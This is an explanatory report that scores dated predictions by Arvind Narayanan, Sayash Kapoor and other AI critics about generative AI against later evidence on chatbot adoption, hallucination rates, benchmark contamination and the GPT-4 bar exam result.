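# How critics of predictive AI judged generative AI, and how their predictions fared

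## Who are these critics, and why did they treat generative AI differently?

Arvind Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor began working with him there as a graduate student. Judges and employers use commercial AI products to forecast what a person will do, such as commit a crime or fail at a job. Narayanan and Kapoor became known for arguing that these products, as a class, do not work. When OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, they wrote about generative AI too, and judged it less harshly. They thought chatbots were useful and improving, but oversold. They have kept publishing on the subject for four years, while the technology has changed enormously, and many of their statements are specific enough to compare with what happened.

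### Two technologies under one name

These critics use "predictive AI" to mean systems that forecast what will happen to a person so that someone can act on the forecast. A well-known example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It uses facts about the defendant to produce a risk score, which a judge may consider when deciding on bail.

Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content on request. A familiar example is ChatGPT, which can write a cover letter when a user asks for one. The chatbot uses a language model, a program trained to continue text. The model uses the text so far to assign a probability to each possible next fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training makes the model more likely to produce answers that people find helpful.

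In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) compare the public debate about AI to a world where "vehicle" is the only word for bikes, trucks and spacecraft. People there argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment, and nobody notices that one side means bikes and the other means trucks. Similarly, ChatGPT and a bank's software for vetting loan applicants are both called AI, though they differ in how they work, who uses them and how they fail.

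### From a talk to a newsletter

The distinction goes back to *How to recognize AI snake oil*, a talk Narayanan gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in November 2019. He used "snake oil" to mean AI that does not and cannot work as its sellers describe. He sorted AI applications into three groups. He said perception, such as face recognition and turning speech into text, was making real and rapid progress, and automated judgement, such as spam filtering and essay grading, was imperfect but improving. He called predicting social outcomes, such as job performance or reoffending, "fundamentally dubious".

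His main evidence on that last group was a mass collaboration run by the sociologist Matthew Salganik and others, in which hundreds of researchers competed to predict how children and their families would fare, using about 13,000 facts about each family. The organisers scored the entries by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model that always guesses the average. The best models hardly beat a linear formula with four variables, although Narayanan said most people would intuitively expect a score between 0.5 and 0.8. He also cited a study of COMPAS by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid. The tool, which used 137 inputs, was right about 65 percent of the time, and a formula that used only age and number of prior offences was right about 67 percent of the time, a difference within the margins of error. The 65 percent probably overstates how well the tool predicts crime, because the data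 record re-arrests, so some of the accuracy may come from predicting whom the police will arrest.

Narayanan put the slides online and they went viral. Within two days he had 40 to 50 invitations to turn the talk into an article or a book, according to *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project*, the post that launched his and Kapoor's newsletter in 2022. He held off because he did not think he understood the subject well enough. In 2020 he and Salganik taught a course on the limits to prediction, and Kapoor, who had built predictive models at Facebook, took it. The class found strong limits nearly everywhere. The one exception was a set of papers in which political scientists reported that AI far outperformed older statistical methods at predicting civil wars. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in each paper, and when they corrected the errors, AI's advantage over methods two decades old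 disappeared.

This episode probably did as much as the talk to shape how they later read news about chatbots. They had seen an impressive, peer-reviewed, and much-cited result disappear when someone checked how the researchers had measured it.

The newsletter and the book were both called AI Snake Oil. Princeton University Press published the book on September 24, 2024. *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online* outlines its chapters: two on prediction, one on the history of generative AI, and others on existential risk, social media and why myths about AI persist. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. It argues that AI is a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity, whose effects will arrive no faster than people and organisations can absorb it. That September they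 renamed the newsletter after the essay. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that the essay had become the most influential thing either of them had done, and that they wanted to move from AI's present and near-term effects to its medium-term future. They planned to finish a book on the theme in late 2026.

The new name also removed a source of confusion, since they had never judged chatbots to be snake oil. Narayanan said "We're not AI skeptics" in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his July keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In November 2026 he and Kapoor founded STABL, a non-profit research group, with the researcher Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly.

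### Why they separated the two

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that predicting a person's future fails because the future is hard to know, and that better software does not make it easier. In their book they imagine three defendants with the same age, number of past offences and family history. One is remorseful, another is innocent, and the last is eager to finish the job. A risk tool gives all three the same score, and no one has the data that would tell them apart. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect little improvement, and in the excerpt that Spike (2024) printed in *Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI*, they write that predictive AI "will likely never work". They think generative AI does work. They call its progress "genuine and remarkable" and describe themselves as cautiously optimistic about it in the long run, though they found the products of the time immature,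 unreliable and easy to misuse. In an interview with Semafor, which Matsakis (2023) published as *The Princeton researchers calling out 'AI snake oil'*, Narayanan used the term snake oil only for AI that does not work at all. He said the problem with generative AI was that it sometimes failed to live up to its hype.

Narayanan did not have to change his scheme much after ChatGPT came out. His 2019 slides already listed deepfakes, which are fabricated but realistic images and videos, alongside face recognition among the technologies that were progressing fast. When the journalist Julia Angwin asked him in early 2023 where ChatGPT belonged, for The Markup's *Decoding the Hype About AI*, he described generation as perception in reverse. For example, a program that has learned to tell cats from dogs has learned much of what it needs to draw a plausible cat.

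That account explains why generative AI works, but it is a poor guide to how much generative AI will improve. Narayanan had evidence of a limit for prediction, since predictions using 13,000 variables were hardly better than those using four. He had no comparable evidence for language models. He explained the progress in perception by saying that the tasks have a right answer, such as whether two photographs show the same person. This explanation fits some of what chatbots do, such as arithmetic, much better than it fits writing an essay. So whenever he and Kapoor forecast a limit for generative AI, they needed a new argument, because they could not base the forecast on their case against predictive AI.

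### The other critics

Several other people who made their names criticising automated decisions also passed judgement on language models.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, was the lead author of the paper that called language models "stochastic parrots". She also wrote *The AI Con* (2025) with the sociologist Alex Hanna. The book covers automated decisions in hiring, sentencing and policing as well as chatbots. Bender told GeekWire that generative AI fails the test she applies to any automation, which includes asking who built the tool, whether they were fairly paid, and whether its evaluation matches the real task.

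Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who, with Joy Buolamwini, exposed racial and gender bias in commercial face-analysis software. She also co-wrote the stochastic parrots paper. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists her work with Émile Torres among challenges to the scientific standing of claims about human-level AI and the motives behind them.

Deborah Raji studies how deployed systems fail. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues built a taxonomy of failures from 283 cases between 2012 and 2021. They complained that people worried about the misuse of language models tended to overlook how little the models could do in practice.

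Angwin led ProPublica's 2016 investigation of racial bias in COMPAS. In a May 2024 New York Times column, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Will A.I. Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* (2024), she likened AI to "a bad intern" whose work is so unreliable that it is often easier to do the task yourself.

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and former hedge-fund analyst, attacked reoffending scores and other opaque formulas in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). In a July 2026 episode of the Super Data Science Podcast, *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On, with Dr. Cathy O'Neil*, she called AI-written text "awful" and dismissed the idea that AI would soon automate all digital work.

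Nevertheless, most of the claims worth checking are from Narayanan and Kapoor, because they made the most dated statements that could turn out false. Much of what the others object to can't be tested this way. Bender told GeekWire that she does not think AI "is a thing" at all, and no later model could settle that. O'Neil's "awful" is a judgement of taste. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote regularly about particular models, tests and trends, often within days of the news. A simple comparison of error counts would be unfair to them, since people who make more testable claims will have more errors on record.

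### Three more terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A programming benchmark might contain several hundred reported bugs and count how many a model fixes. Raji and Bender were early critics of the weight the field gives these scores. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Denton and colleagues questioned the habit of treating a few influential tests as milestones toward general intelligence.

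An agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop to carry out a task over many steps. The model writes a command, for instance to open a file. Ordinary software executes the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next command. In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan call the code, prompts and tools around the model that make this possible the "scaffold". The same model can do better or worse depending on its scaffold, which complicates any claim about what the model itself can do.

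AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a disputed term for AI that matches people across most or all intellectual work. Narayanan said in his 2026 keynote that the definitions fall into two main groups. Some require a system to be humanlike across a range of mental abilities, and others require it to perform a range of economically valuable tasks. A system could meet the second kind of definition but not the first, so a prediction about AGI is hard to check unless its author says which definition they mean.

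### How the scoring works

In this report, a call is a dated statement about generative AI that is specific enough to check against later events. One example is Narayanan's remark to Semafor in September 2023 that scaling, or building ever larger models, had "already basically stopped yielding dividends." A statement like "Chatbots are overhyped" is too vague to count. The claim that predictive AI will likely never work can also be checked, but it is not scored because it isn't about generative AI.

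Each call receives one of four verdicts, on the evidence available in December 2026:

| Verdict | When it applies |
| --- | --- |
| Held | Events bear the call out. |
| Partly held | Events bear out a substantial part of the call and contradict the rest, or the call was hedged and the hedge left real room for what happened. |
| Failed | Events contradict the call. |
| Open | The time it refers to has not come, or the evidence is too thin or too divided to decide. |

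This report judges hedged predictions more leniently than flat ones. Somebody who writes "we suspect" or "it is far from obvious" admits that things may go the other way, and if they do, that person was less wrong than someone who ruled the outcome out. Narayanan used both styles in the Semafor interview. He "very strongly" suspected that entire sectors were selling snake oil, but softened his sentence about scaling only with the word "basically". Because a critic who hedged everything would almost never fail, a hedge reduces the blame only in proportion to the doubt it expresses, and "very strongly suspect" expresses little doubt.

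Claims about existing products should be judged against those products as they were at the time. Early in 2023 Narayanan told Raconteur, a business magazine, that people should not treat chatbots as trusted sources where accuracy is vital, as in health information. He added that he did not think the problem insoluble, "it's just not there yet". Only evidence about the chatbots of early 2023 could refute that, so a far more accurate chatbot released in 2026 does not. The same goes for any statement about a product "in its current form". The later product would count against him if he had said that chatbots would never become accurate enough. A correct claim about the present can be a bad guide two years later, particularly for readers who took it as a forecast, but it should not be counted as a failed prediction.

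The verdicts are this reference's own. Some depend on how much one reads into a single word, so another reader could reasonably move a prediction to an adjacent row of the table.

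## What did they say when ChatGPT appeared, and what happened?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it had more than a million registered users by December 5, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). In their first assessment of it, published in their newsletter on December 6, Narayanan and Kapoor called ChatGPT a bullshit generator that could still be amazingly useful. They were right that chatbots would state falsehoods as fluently as facts, but underestimated how soon ordinary people would use chatbots anyway.

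### What they argued

Narayanan and Kapoor took the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined it as speech intended to persuade without regard for the truth. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Narayanan told The Markup that they meant the word as a fairly precise description, not a moral judgement.

The charge follows from how developers train a language model. They feed it enormous amounts of text and adjust it until it gives high probabilities to the words that come next. Nothing in this procedure labels a sentence true or false. The model still gets many facts right, because people have written the correct answer to a common question so often that it is the most likely continuation. For example, a model trained on thousands of pages about France will complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". But if somebody asks when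 a village church was built and the training text hardly mentions that church, the model still supplies a plausible year in the same confident tone, because it has learned that a year belongs in the answer. Narayanan described ChatGPT's true statements as a side effect of its being plausible and persuasive.

Users cannot tell a good answer from a bad one unless they already know the subject. Narayanan and Kapoor asked ChatGPT some basic questions about information security, and most of the answers sounded right but weren't. They concluded that using ChatGPT "in its current form" would be a bad idea for education or for answering health questions. They wrote that even a 10 percent failure rate is too high for many applications. They also pointed to Galactica, a language model for scientists whose public demonstration Meta had taken down after three days of criticism.

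They still expected language models to be very useful for three kinds of task:

- **Tasks where the answer is easy to check.** If a chatbot points to a bug in a program, the programmer can look at that line and see whether the chatbot is right.
- **Tasks where truth is irrelevant**, such as writing fiction or jokes.
- **Tasks where the training data contains a source of truth.** Their example was translation. Many web pages exist in several languages, and a model can learn from them which sentences correspond. They noted that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, already translated about as well as specialised software.

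Six of their statements are specific enough to score:

| What they wrote in December 2022 | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| It was "far from obvious" that people would soon use chatbots in everyday life for learning, search or conversation. | Partly held, and only because of the hedge |
| They suspected that legitimate uses would stay "relatively circumscribed" unless accuracy improved. | Partly held |
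| Language models were "quite far" from producing texts as long as a novel, though no fundamental barrier stood in the way of progress. | Held |
| It was unclear whether generating code and then checking it would be faster than writing it by hand. | Held |
| They suspected that even experts were finding it harder to spot mistakes. | Open |
| The accuracy problem was "not necessarily hopeless", because models showed some ability to judge their own answers. | Held |

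### Everyday use came quickly

ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users after one year and almost 350 million after two, according to Chatterji and colleagues, economists from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard. By the end of July 2025 it had more than 700 million, or nearly a tenth of the world's adults. A year later OpenAI announced that it had passed a billion, according to the AFP report *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

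These totals probably overstate the number of people. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that someone with two accounts is counted twice, as is someone who uses ChatGPT without logging in and then clears the browser's cookies. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* adds that no reliable public estimate exists of how many distinct people are among the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI announced in September 2026. But even if a third of those were duplicates, 800 million people would remain. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 100 million users pay for the service.

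Surveys avoid the double counting, and they show a more divided public. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them every day. Six in ten of those who never used them gave lack of interest as a major reason. Fewer cited privacy or accuracy, though inaccuracy did put some people off, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected.

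Narayanan and Kapoor had named learning, search and conversation as the everyday uses they doubted. Learning is now a major use. Chatterji and colleagues found that 10.2 percent of messages to ChatGPT were requests for tutoring or teaching, in a sample that excluded users who gave their age as under 18. Younger users probably rely on it more for learning. For *Recommendations for Industry*, the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed nearly 3,000 teenagers in the United States, Brazil and France, and learning was the most common use in all three countries. A majority said chatbots helped them understand material more deeply, but a substantial share said they felt less creative when using AI.

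Search engines have survived, but "search replacement" is a fair description of what many people now do with chatbots. The share of ChatGPT messages in which people sought information rose from 14 to 24 percent in the year to mid-2025, and Chatterji and colleagues call this use a very close substitute for web search. In the Pew survey, about four in ten American adults said they used chatbots to look for information, and six in ten said they read the AI summaries above ordinary search results.

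Estimates of how much people use chatbots for conversation depend on whether researchers count messages or people. Chatterji and colleagues classified only 1.9 percent of messages as about relationships and personal reflection. Surveys of users give much higher figures. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports on a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, 68 percent had asked it for advice, and 82 percent had used it to look something up. In Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, Gottfried and colleagues found that one in ten American adults used chatbots for emotional support, as did one in five of those under 30. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) puts significant emotional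 or social use at 27 percent of online American adults.

The low and high figures can both be right, because someone who confides in a chatbot once a month counts fully in a survey of people but hardly at all in a count of messages. The ChatGPT data also leave out apps built for companionship. Many of these relationships seem lukewarm, since young people in most of the countries Gallup studied were more likely to rate their AI companion medium than high or low. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers could not tell whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

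So people soon took up all three of the uses that Narayanan and Kapoor doubted. Their prediction would count as failed if they had not hedged it. Some contrary evidence was available at the time. On the day the post appeared, Ethan Mollick, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania, replied that he had shown ChatGPT to a law partner, a fund operator, an educator and a game designer, and that all of them immediately saw uses for it despite its limits. Upcarta's *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator. But it can still be amazingly useful* (2022) records his reply.

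Their reasoning was sensible, though. When GPT-3 came out in 2020, people confidently predicted a "Cambrian explosion" of applications. Two and a half years later, Narayanan and Kapoor could find no mainstream ones except GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, so they expected the excitement about ChatGPT to come to little too. The comparison probably misled them because GPT-3 was mostly a tool for developers to build products on, whereas anyone could type a question into ChatGPT for free.

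Narayanan went further early in 2023, when he told The Markup that he did not think language models were even on the scale of the internet, search engines or smartphones. They are now on that scale by number of users, but he was talking about how deeply a technology reshapes industries, and that question is still unsettled. He seems to have raised his estimate since, because the 2025 essay on normal technology compares AI to electricity.

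### The uses that won out

Narayanan and Kapoor described well what ChatGPT was good for in its first months, but were much less successful at predicting how people would use it later. They gave programming, fiction and translation as examples of suitable tasks. Chatterji and colleagues found that programming made up 4.2 percent of messages, and games and role play 0.4 percent. Fiction was the least common of the five kinds of writing request they distinguished. Almost half of messages asked for information or practical guidance, such as how-to advice, where a confident error is most likely to mislead someone.

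The pattern also appears outside rich countries. A 2026 paper by other researchers, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, covers conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They found a mix of topics close to the one OpenAI reports worldwide, with slightly more information-seeking and writing and slightly less technical help. Early users mainly wanted writing and technical help, but guidance and information had overtaken these by 2025. In Brazil, writing briefly exceeded 40 percent of use, then fell sharply.

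Two things count in Narayanan and Kapoor's favour. Their rule about easy checking covers far more than debugging. About two-thirds of writing requests are for ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text the user supplied, and someone who wants a politer version of an email can judge the result by reading it. The consumer figures also understate programming because, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), they leave out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Chatterji and colleagues cite a study of Anthropic's chatbot Claude in which programming made up 33 percent of work-related conversations.

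The prediction was that legitimate uses would stay limited unless accuracy improved. Accuracy did improve, partly because developers changed the training. Narayanan and Kapoor were right in 2022 that training involved no source of truth, but by 2025 Chatterji and colleagues were describing a later stage of training that can supply one. Developers give the model problems with known answers, such as sums, and use a program to reward correct attempts. This method works best where software can check the answer, so it helps more with arithmetic than with a question about a rash. ChatGPT can also search the web before it answers.

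The verdict is "partly held" rather than "held" because people did not wait for the improvement. Hundreds of millions were asking ChatGPT for information while the best models still got hard factual questions wrong about as often as right. Narayanan and Kapoor had thought that the lack of a source of truth would be a "deal breaker" for most uses, but it wasn't one for most users. The two critics could still reply that they were writing about *legitimate* uses, and that a popular use can be a bad idea.

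### Novels and computer code

A language model can handle only a limited amount of text at once. For the model behind the first ChatGPT, the limit was about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), or 3,000 English words, including both the conversation and the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor gave this limit as the reason models were "quite far" from writing novels, and they were right about the models of the day.

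The limit did not last. In May 2023 Anthropic offered a version of Claude that handled 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words, the length of an ordinary novel. In February 2024 Google announced a model that handled a million tokens. Readers who took "quite far" to mean many years got the wrong impression, but Narayanan and Kapoor had said in the same passage that they saw no fundamental barrier to improvement. Their statement also concerned only length, and fitting a novel into a model's working space is easier than writing a good one.

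They thought a programmer could in theory check a model's code, but that checking it might take longer than writing it. They also worried about security, citing a study in which Copilot produced insecure code 40 percent of the time, though they acknowledged that the study didn't compare Copilot with human programmers.

Experiments left this question unsettled for years. In early 2023 researchers from Microsoft, GitHub and MIT reported that programmers with Copilot finished a set exercise 56 percent faster than those without it. In July 2025 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported that 16 experienced developers working on large projects they knew well took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI tools. Afterwards, the developers believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. "Unclear" was therefore a good summary from 2022 until well into 2025, but it would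 be a poor one now that agents carry out large software projects.

### How often chatbots still make things up

Narayanan and Kapoor warned that a chatbot can answer confidently when it does not know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures this with its benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which has 6,000 difficult questions in business, law, health, the humanities, science and engineering, and software engineering. A model may decline to answer.

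The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. A rate of 60 percent therefore does not mean that 60 percent of the model's answers are wrong. It means that when the model lacked the right answer, it guessed 60 percent of the time and declined the rest. Here are three invented models, each given 100 questions:

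| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 12 | 8 | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% | 80 ÷ 92 = 87% |
| B | 50 | 2 | 48 | 2 ÷ 50 = 4% | 50 ÷ 52 = 96% |
| C | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 ÷ 60 = 50% | 40 ÷ 70 = 57% |

Model A answers the most questions correctly and has the worst hallucination rate, but it gives fewer than half as many wrong answers as Model C, whose rate is lower. Model B answers far fewer questions correctly than A, but users have more reason to believe the answers it does give. The rate alone also doesn't measure knowledge, since a model that declined every question would get a perfect score of zero. In September 2026, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis's rankings, at 1 percent.

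The firm therefore also publishes an index that amounts to the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, with 57 percent right, but it came third on the index with 20 points, according to Artificial Analysis. Those figures imply it got about 37 percent wrong and declined to answer about 6 percent, a hallucination rate of roughly 86 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered fewer questions correctly but led the index with 33 points.

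Models have improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero. Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with 13 points, and only four of the 40 models tested scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026 the top score was 44. The highest accuracy rose from 57 percent in April to 67 percent in September. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 79 percent, according to Artificial Analysis, though on a revised version of the test.

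But hallucination rates still differ widely between companies' models. In the firm's autumn 2026 tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50 percent, both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11 percent and its Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4 percent, both at high effort.

This spread means that the word "bullshitter" fits some current chatbots much better than others. It also supports the most hopeful remark in the 2022 post, where Narayanan and Kapoor noted that a language model asked to assess its own proposed answers did far better than chance, and that developers were trying to build this ability into chatbots. A model that declines 96 percent of the time when it lacks the answer must have something like this ability. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a stronger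 claim in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*. He granted that language models had their uses but held that their recurring technical problems were inherent to the technology. The spread counts against this claim, at least for bluffing, which varies so much between models of the same general type that it must depend heavily on how companies train them.

Their suspicion that experts would find mistakes harder to spot has been neither confirmed nor refuted, because counts of wrong answers don't measure how convincing those answers were. One good early example in its favor came from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Within a week of ChatGPT's release, users had posted thousands of incorrect answers generated with it. The answers looked right, so experts had to vet them, and the site banned answers generated with ChatGPT. The errors of a model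 that is usually right are plausibly harder to catch, since readers relax and only the difficult cases are left. To find out, researchers would have to give experts answers from older and newer models and compare how many errors they miss.

### Health questions

About 20 percent of American adults use chatbots for medical advice, according to Pew figures reported by Good Morning America. Narayanan and Kapoor warned against this in 2022, and a later trial suggests that a more knowledgeable model does not remove the problem.

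Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave nearly 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what the condition might be and what kind of care to seek. Three language models named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People who consulted the same models named one less than 35 percent of the time, no better than a control group who used whatever methods they normally would. Users often left out important details, and the models often mixed good suggestions with bad ones.

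The models in the trial date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The trial still supports the warning, though in a way that Narayanan and Kapoor did not foresee. They worried that the chatbot would not have the right answer, but in the trial it usually did, and patients failed to get that answer from it.

### Critics who went further

Narayanan and Kapoor thought chatbots useful from the start. Some other critics were harsher, but they were not all making the same complaint.

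In early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Chirag Shah and Emily Bender of the University of Washington published *Situating Search*. They were responding to a proposal by Google researchers to replace the list of search results with a language model that answers directly. They objected that such a model could make things up, and that even a correct answer would deprive people of the chance to compare sources. Someone who looks up a drug's side effects in an ordinary search engine can weigh a hospital's page against the manufacturer's page and a patients' forum, but a single fluent paragraph hides the differences between them. This second objection still applies. Chatbots that search the web now often link to their sources, but this only partly solves the problem because readers have to click the links. With six in ten American adults reading AI search summaries, the problem affects far more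 people than it did when Shah and Bender raised it.

In a 2024 column that likened AI to a bad intern, Julia Angwin doubted that it was useful because it was unreliable. But people mostly use it more after the first few weeks, which would be surprising if it were usually more trouble than doing the task yourself. OpenAI reported in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) that users sent 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Gottfried and colleagues found that three in ten American adults thought chatbots helped their productivity, while one in twenty thought they hurt it.

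Angwin's column was a partly accurate description of the tools of 2024. Her point that has held up best is that any estimate of the time AI saves should account for the time spent checking and correcting its output. People's own reports of time saved are weak evidence against her, because the programmers in METR's study felt faster while they were working more slowly.

Bender and Alex Hanna came closest to denying that chatbots are useful at all. *The AI Con* (2025) calls chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines" and attributes the enthusiasm for them to a sales campaign. As a claim that people wouldn't find uses for chatbots, this failed. A sales campaign can explain why someone tries a free product once, but it doesn't explain well why the earliest ChatGPT users were sending more messages in 2025 than ever before, as Chatterji and colleagues found. Bender and Hanna could correctly answer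 that heavy use doesn't prove benefit, since people also spend hours on things that do them no good, but that is a weaker claim than that the technology doesn't work.

The critics have a stronger case when they insist that developers should test a system on the task people will use it for. In the Oxford trial of medical advice, the models would have been right 95 percent of the time if tested alone, but people who used them did no better than people who didn't.

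## Were they right that benchmark scores say little about real work?

Narayanan and Kapoor were already warning about the gap between tests and use in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model than the one behind the first ChatGPT. OpenAI disclosed very little about how it had built GPT-4 but advertised its results on professional exams, above all a score around the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, the two critics objected that GPT-4 might have seen exam questions during training, and that even if it hadn't, an exam designed for people reveals little about how a chatbot would do at work. Both objections have held up well. Many readers probably also concluded that models score well mainly because they have memorised the answers, which later evidence has not supported.

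### Questions GPT-4 had seen before

Researchers call a test contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data. Contamination inflates the model's score, as a leaked exam paper inflates a student's mark.

The best evidence came from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. Every contest has a date, so anyone can separate problems published before GPT-4's training data ended, in September 2021, from later ones. Horace He, a programmer, pointed out that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried problems from different parts of 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones from before September 5, but none from after September 12. When they entered only a problem's title, GPT-4 produced a link to its contest, with the round number off by one. GPT-4 had no internet access, so it must have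 memorised the link.

This shows that GPT-4 had memorised some problems, but not that OpenAI had published an inflated coding score. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that OpenAI had used recent Codeforces problems and reported a poor result. They were worried about the other exams, whose questions they could not sort by date.

OpenAI had checked those exams for contamination. It took three random strings of 50 characters from each question, searched the training data for them, and recalculated the score without the questions that matched. Narayanan and Kapoor called this method brittle because it could miss a copy of a question with different names and numbers. They suggested measuring how similar two texts are in meaning, but acknowledged that there is no objective cutoff for too much similarity.

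The evidence of contamination is weakest for the two exams that got the most attention. Narayanan and Kapoor said in a footnote that OpenAI's collaborators had apparently given GPT-4 a new bar exam. But Martínez (2024) reports in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* that the multiple-choice questions were official ones that the examiners sell through authorised resellers. That makes free copies less likely to be on the web, though some may be. Microsoft and OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on medical exam questions that were behind a paywall.

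### What a bar exam measures

The other objection concerns construct validity, or how well a test measures what its users say it measures. Bar examiners set questions to judge who is fit to practise law because they can't watch every candidate advise clients for a year. This works tolerably well for people, because somebody who has learned enough law to pass has usually picked up other abilities, such as following an argument or knowing that a cited case has to exist. A language model can learn to pass without acquiring those other abilities. In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up, a mistake that hardly any newly qualified lawyer would make unaided.

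Narayanan and Kapoor credited this point to Emily Bender. They added that the bar exam overemphasises subject knowledge, which is what language models are good at, and underemphasises practical skills. They also argued that any two bar questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's daily tasks. A model that has studied thousands of old questions could therefore do well on new ones and still be of little help with a client. If so, removing every leaked question would not make the exam a good measure of usefulness.

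The 90th percentile also had a simpler problem. A percentile depends on who else took the test, and OpenAI did not explain how it had calculated this one. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, found that a score of about 298 out of 400 comes near the 90th percentile only in comparison with people who sat the exam in February. Most of those people had failed it the previous July. Martínez estimated GPT-4's standing against other groups:

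| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 15th |

The paper's abstract gives 48th rather than 45th for the last group. The figures for the last two groups depend on statistical assumptions, including that scores follow a bell curve. The researchers who first gave GPT-4 the exam reject the lower estimates, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The essay marks are doubtful in any case, because the original graders had no training as bar examiners and compared GPT-4's essays with sample good answers instead of using the official marking guide.

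GPT-4 would still have passed in most states that use the exam, where the passing score is usually 270. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half, GPT-4 got 75.6 percent of the answers right, compared with 75.7 percent originally. So the performance was real, but OpenAI had made it look better by comparing GPT-4 with a weak group of candidates.

### Did GPT-4 get worse?

In July 2023 a paper by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou went viral because it seemed to show that GPT-4 was getting worse. They compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 on four tasks: recognising prime numbers, answering sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles. The reported declines were in recognising primes and writing code. Both models did slightly better on the puzzles in June, according to *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be*.

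In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor replied by distinguishing a model's capabilities, the things it can do, from its behaviour, which is what it does when given a particular prompt. They explained that chatbots acquire their capabilities in an expensive first phase of training that developers do not repeat. Developers then adjust the behaviour cheaply and often through fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected a model's behaviour to change a lot from month to month, and its capabilities hardly at all.

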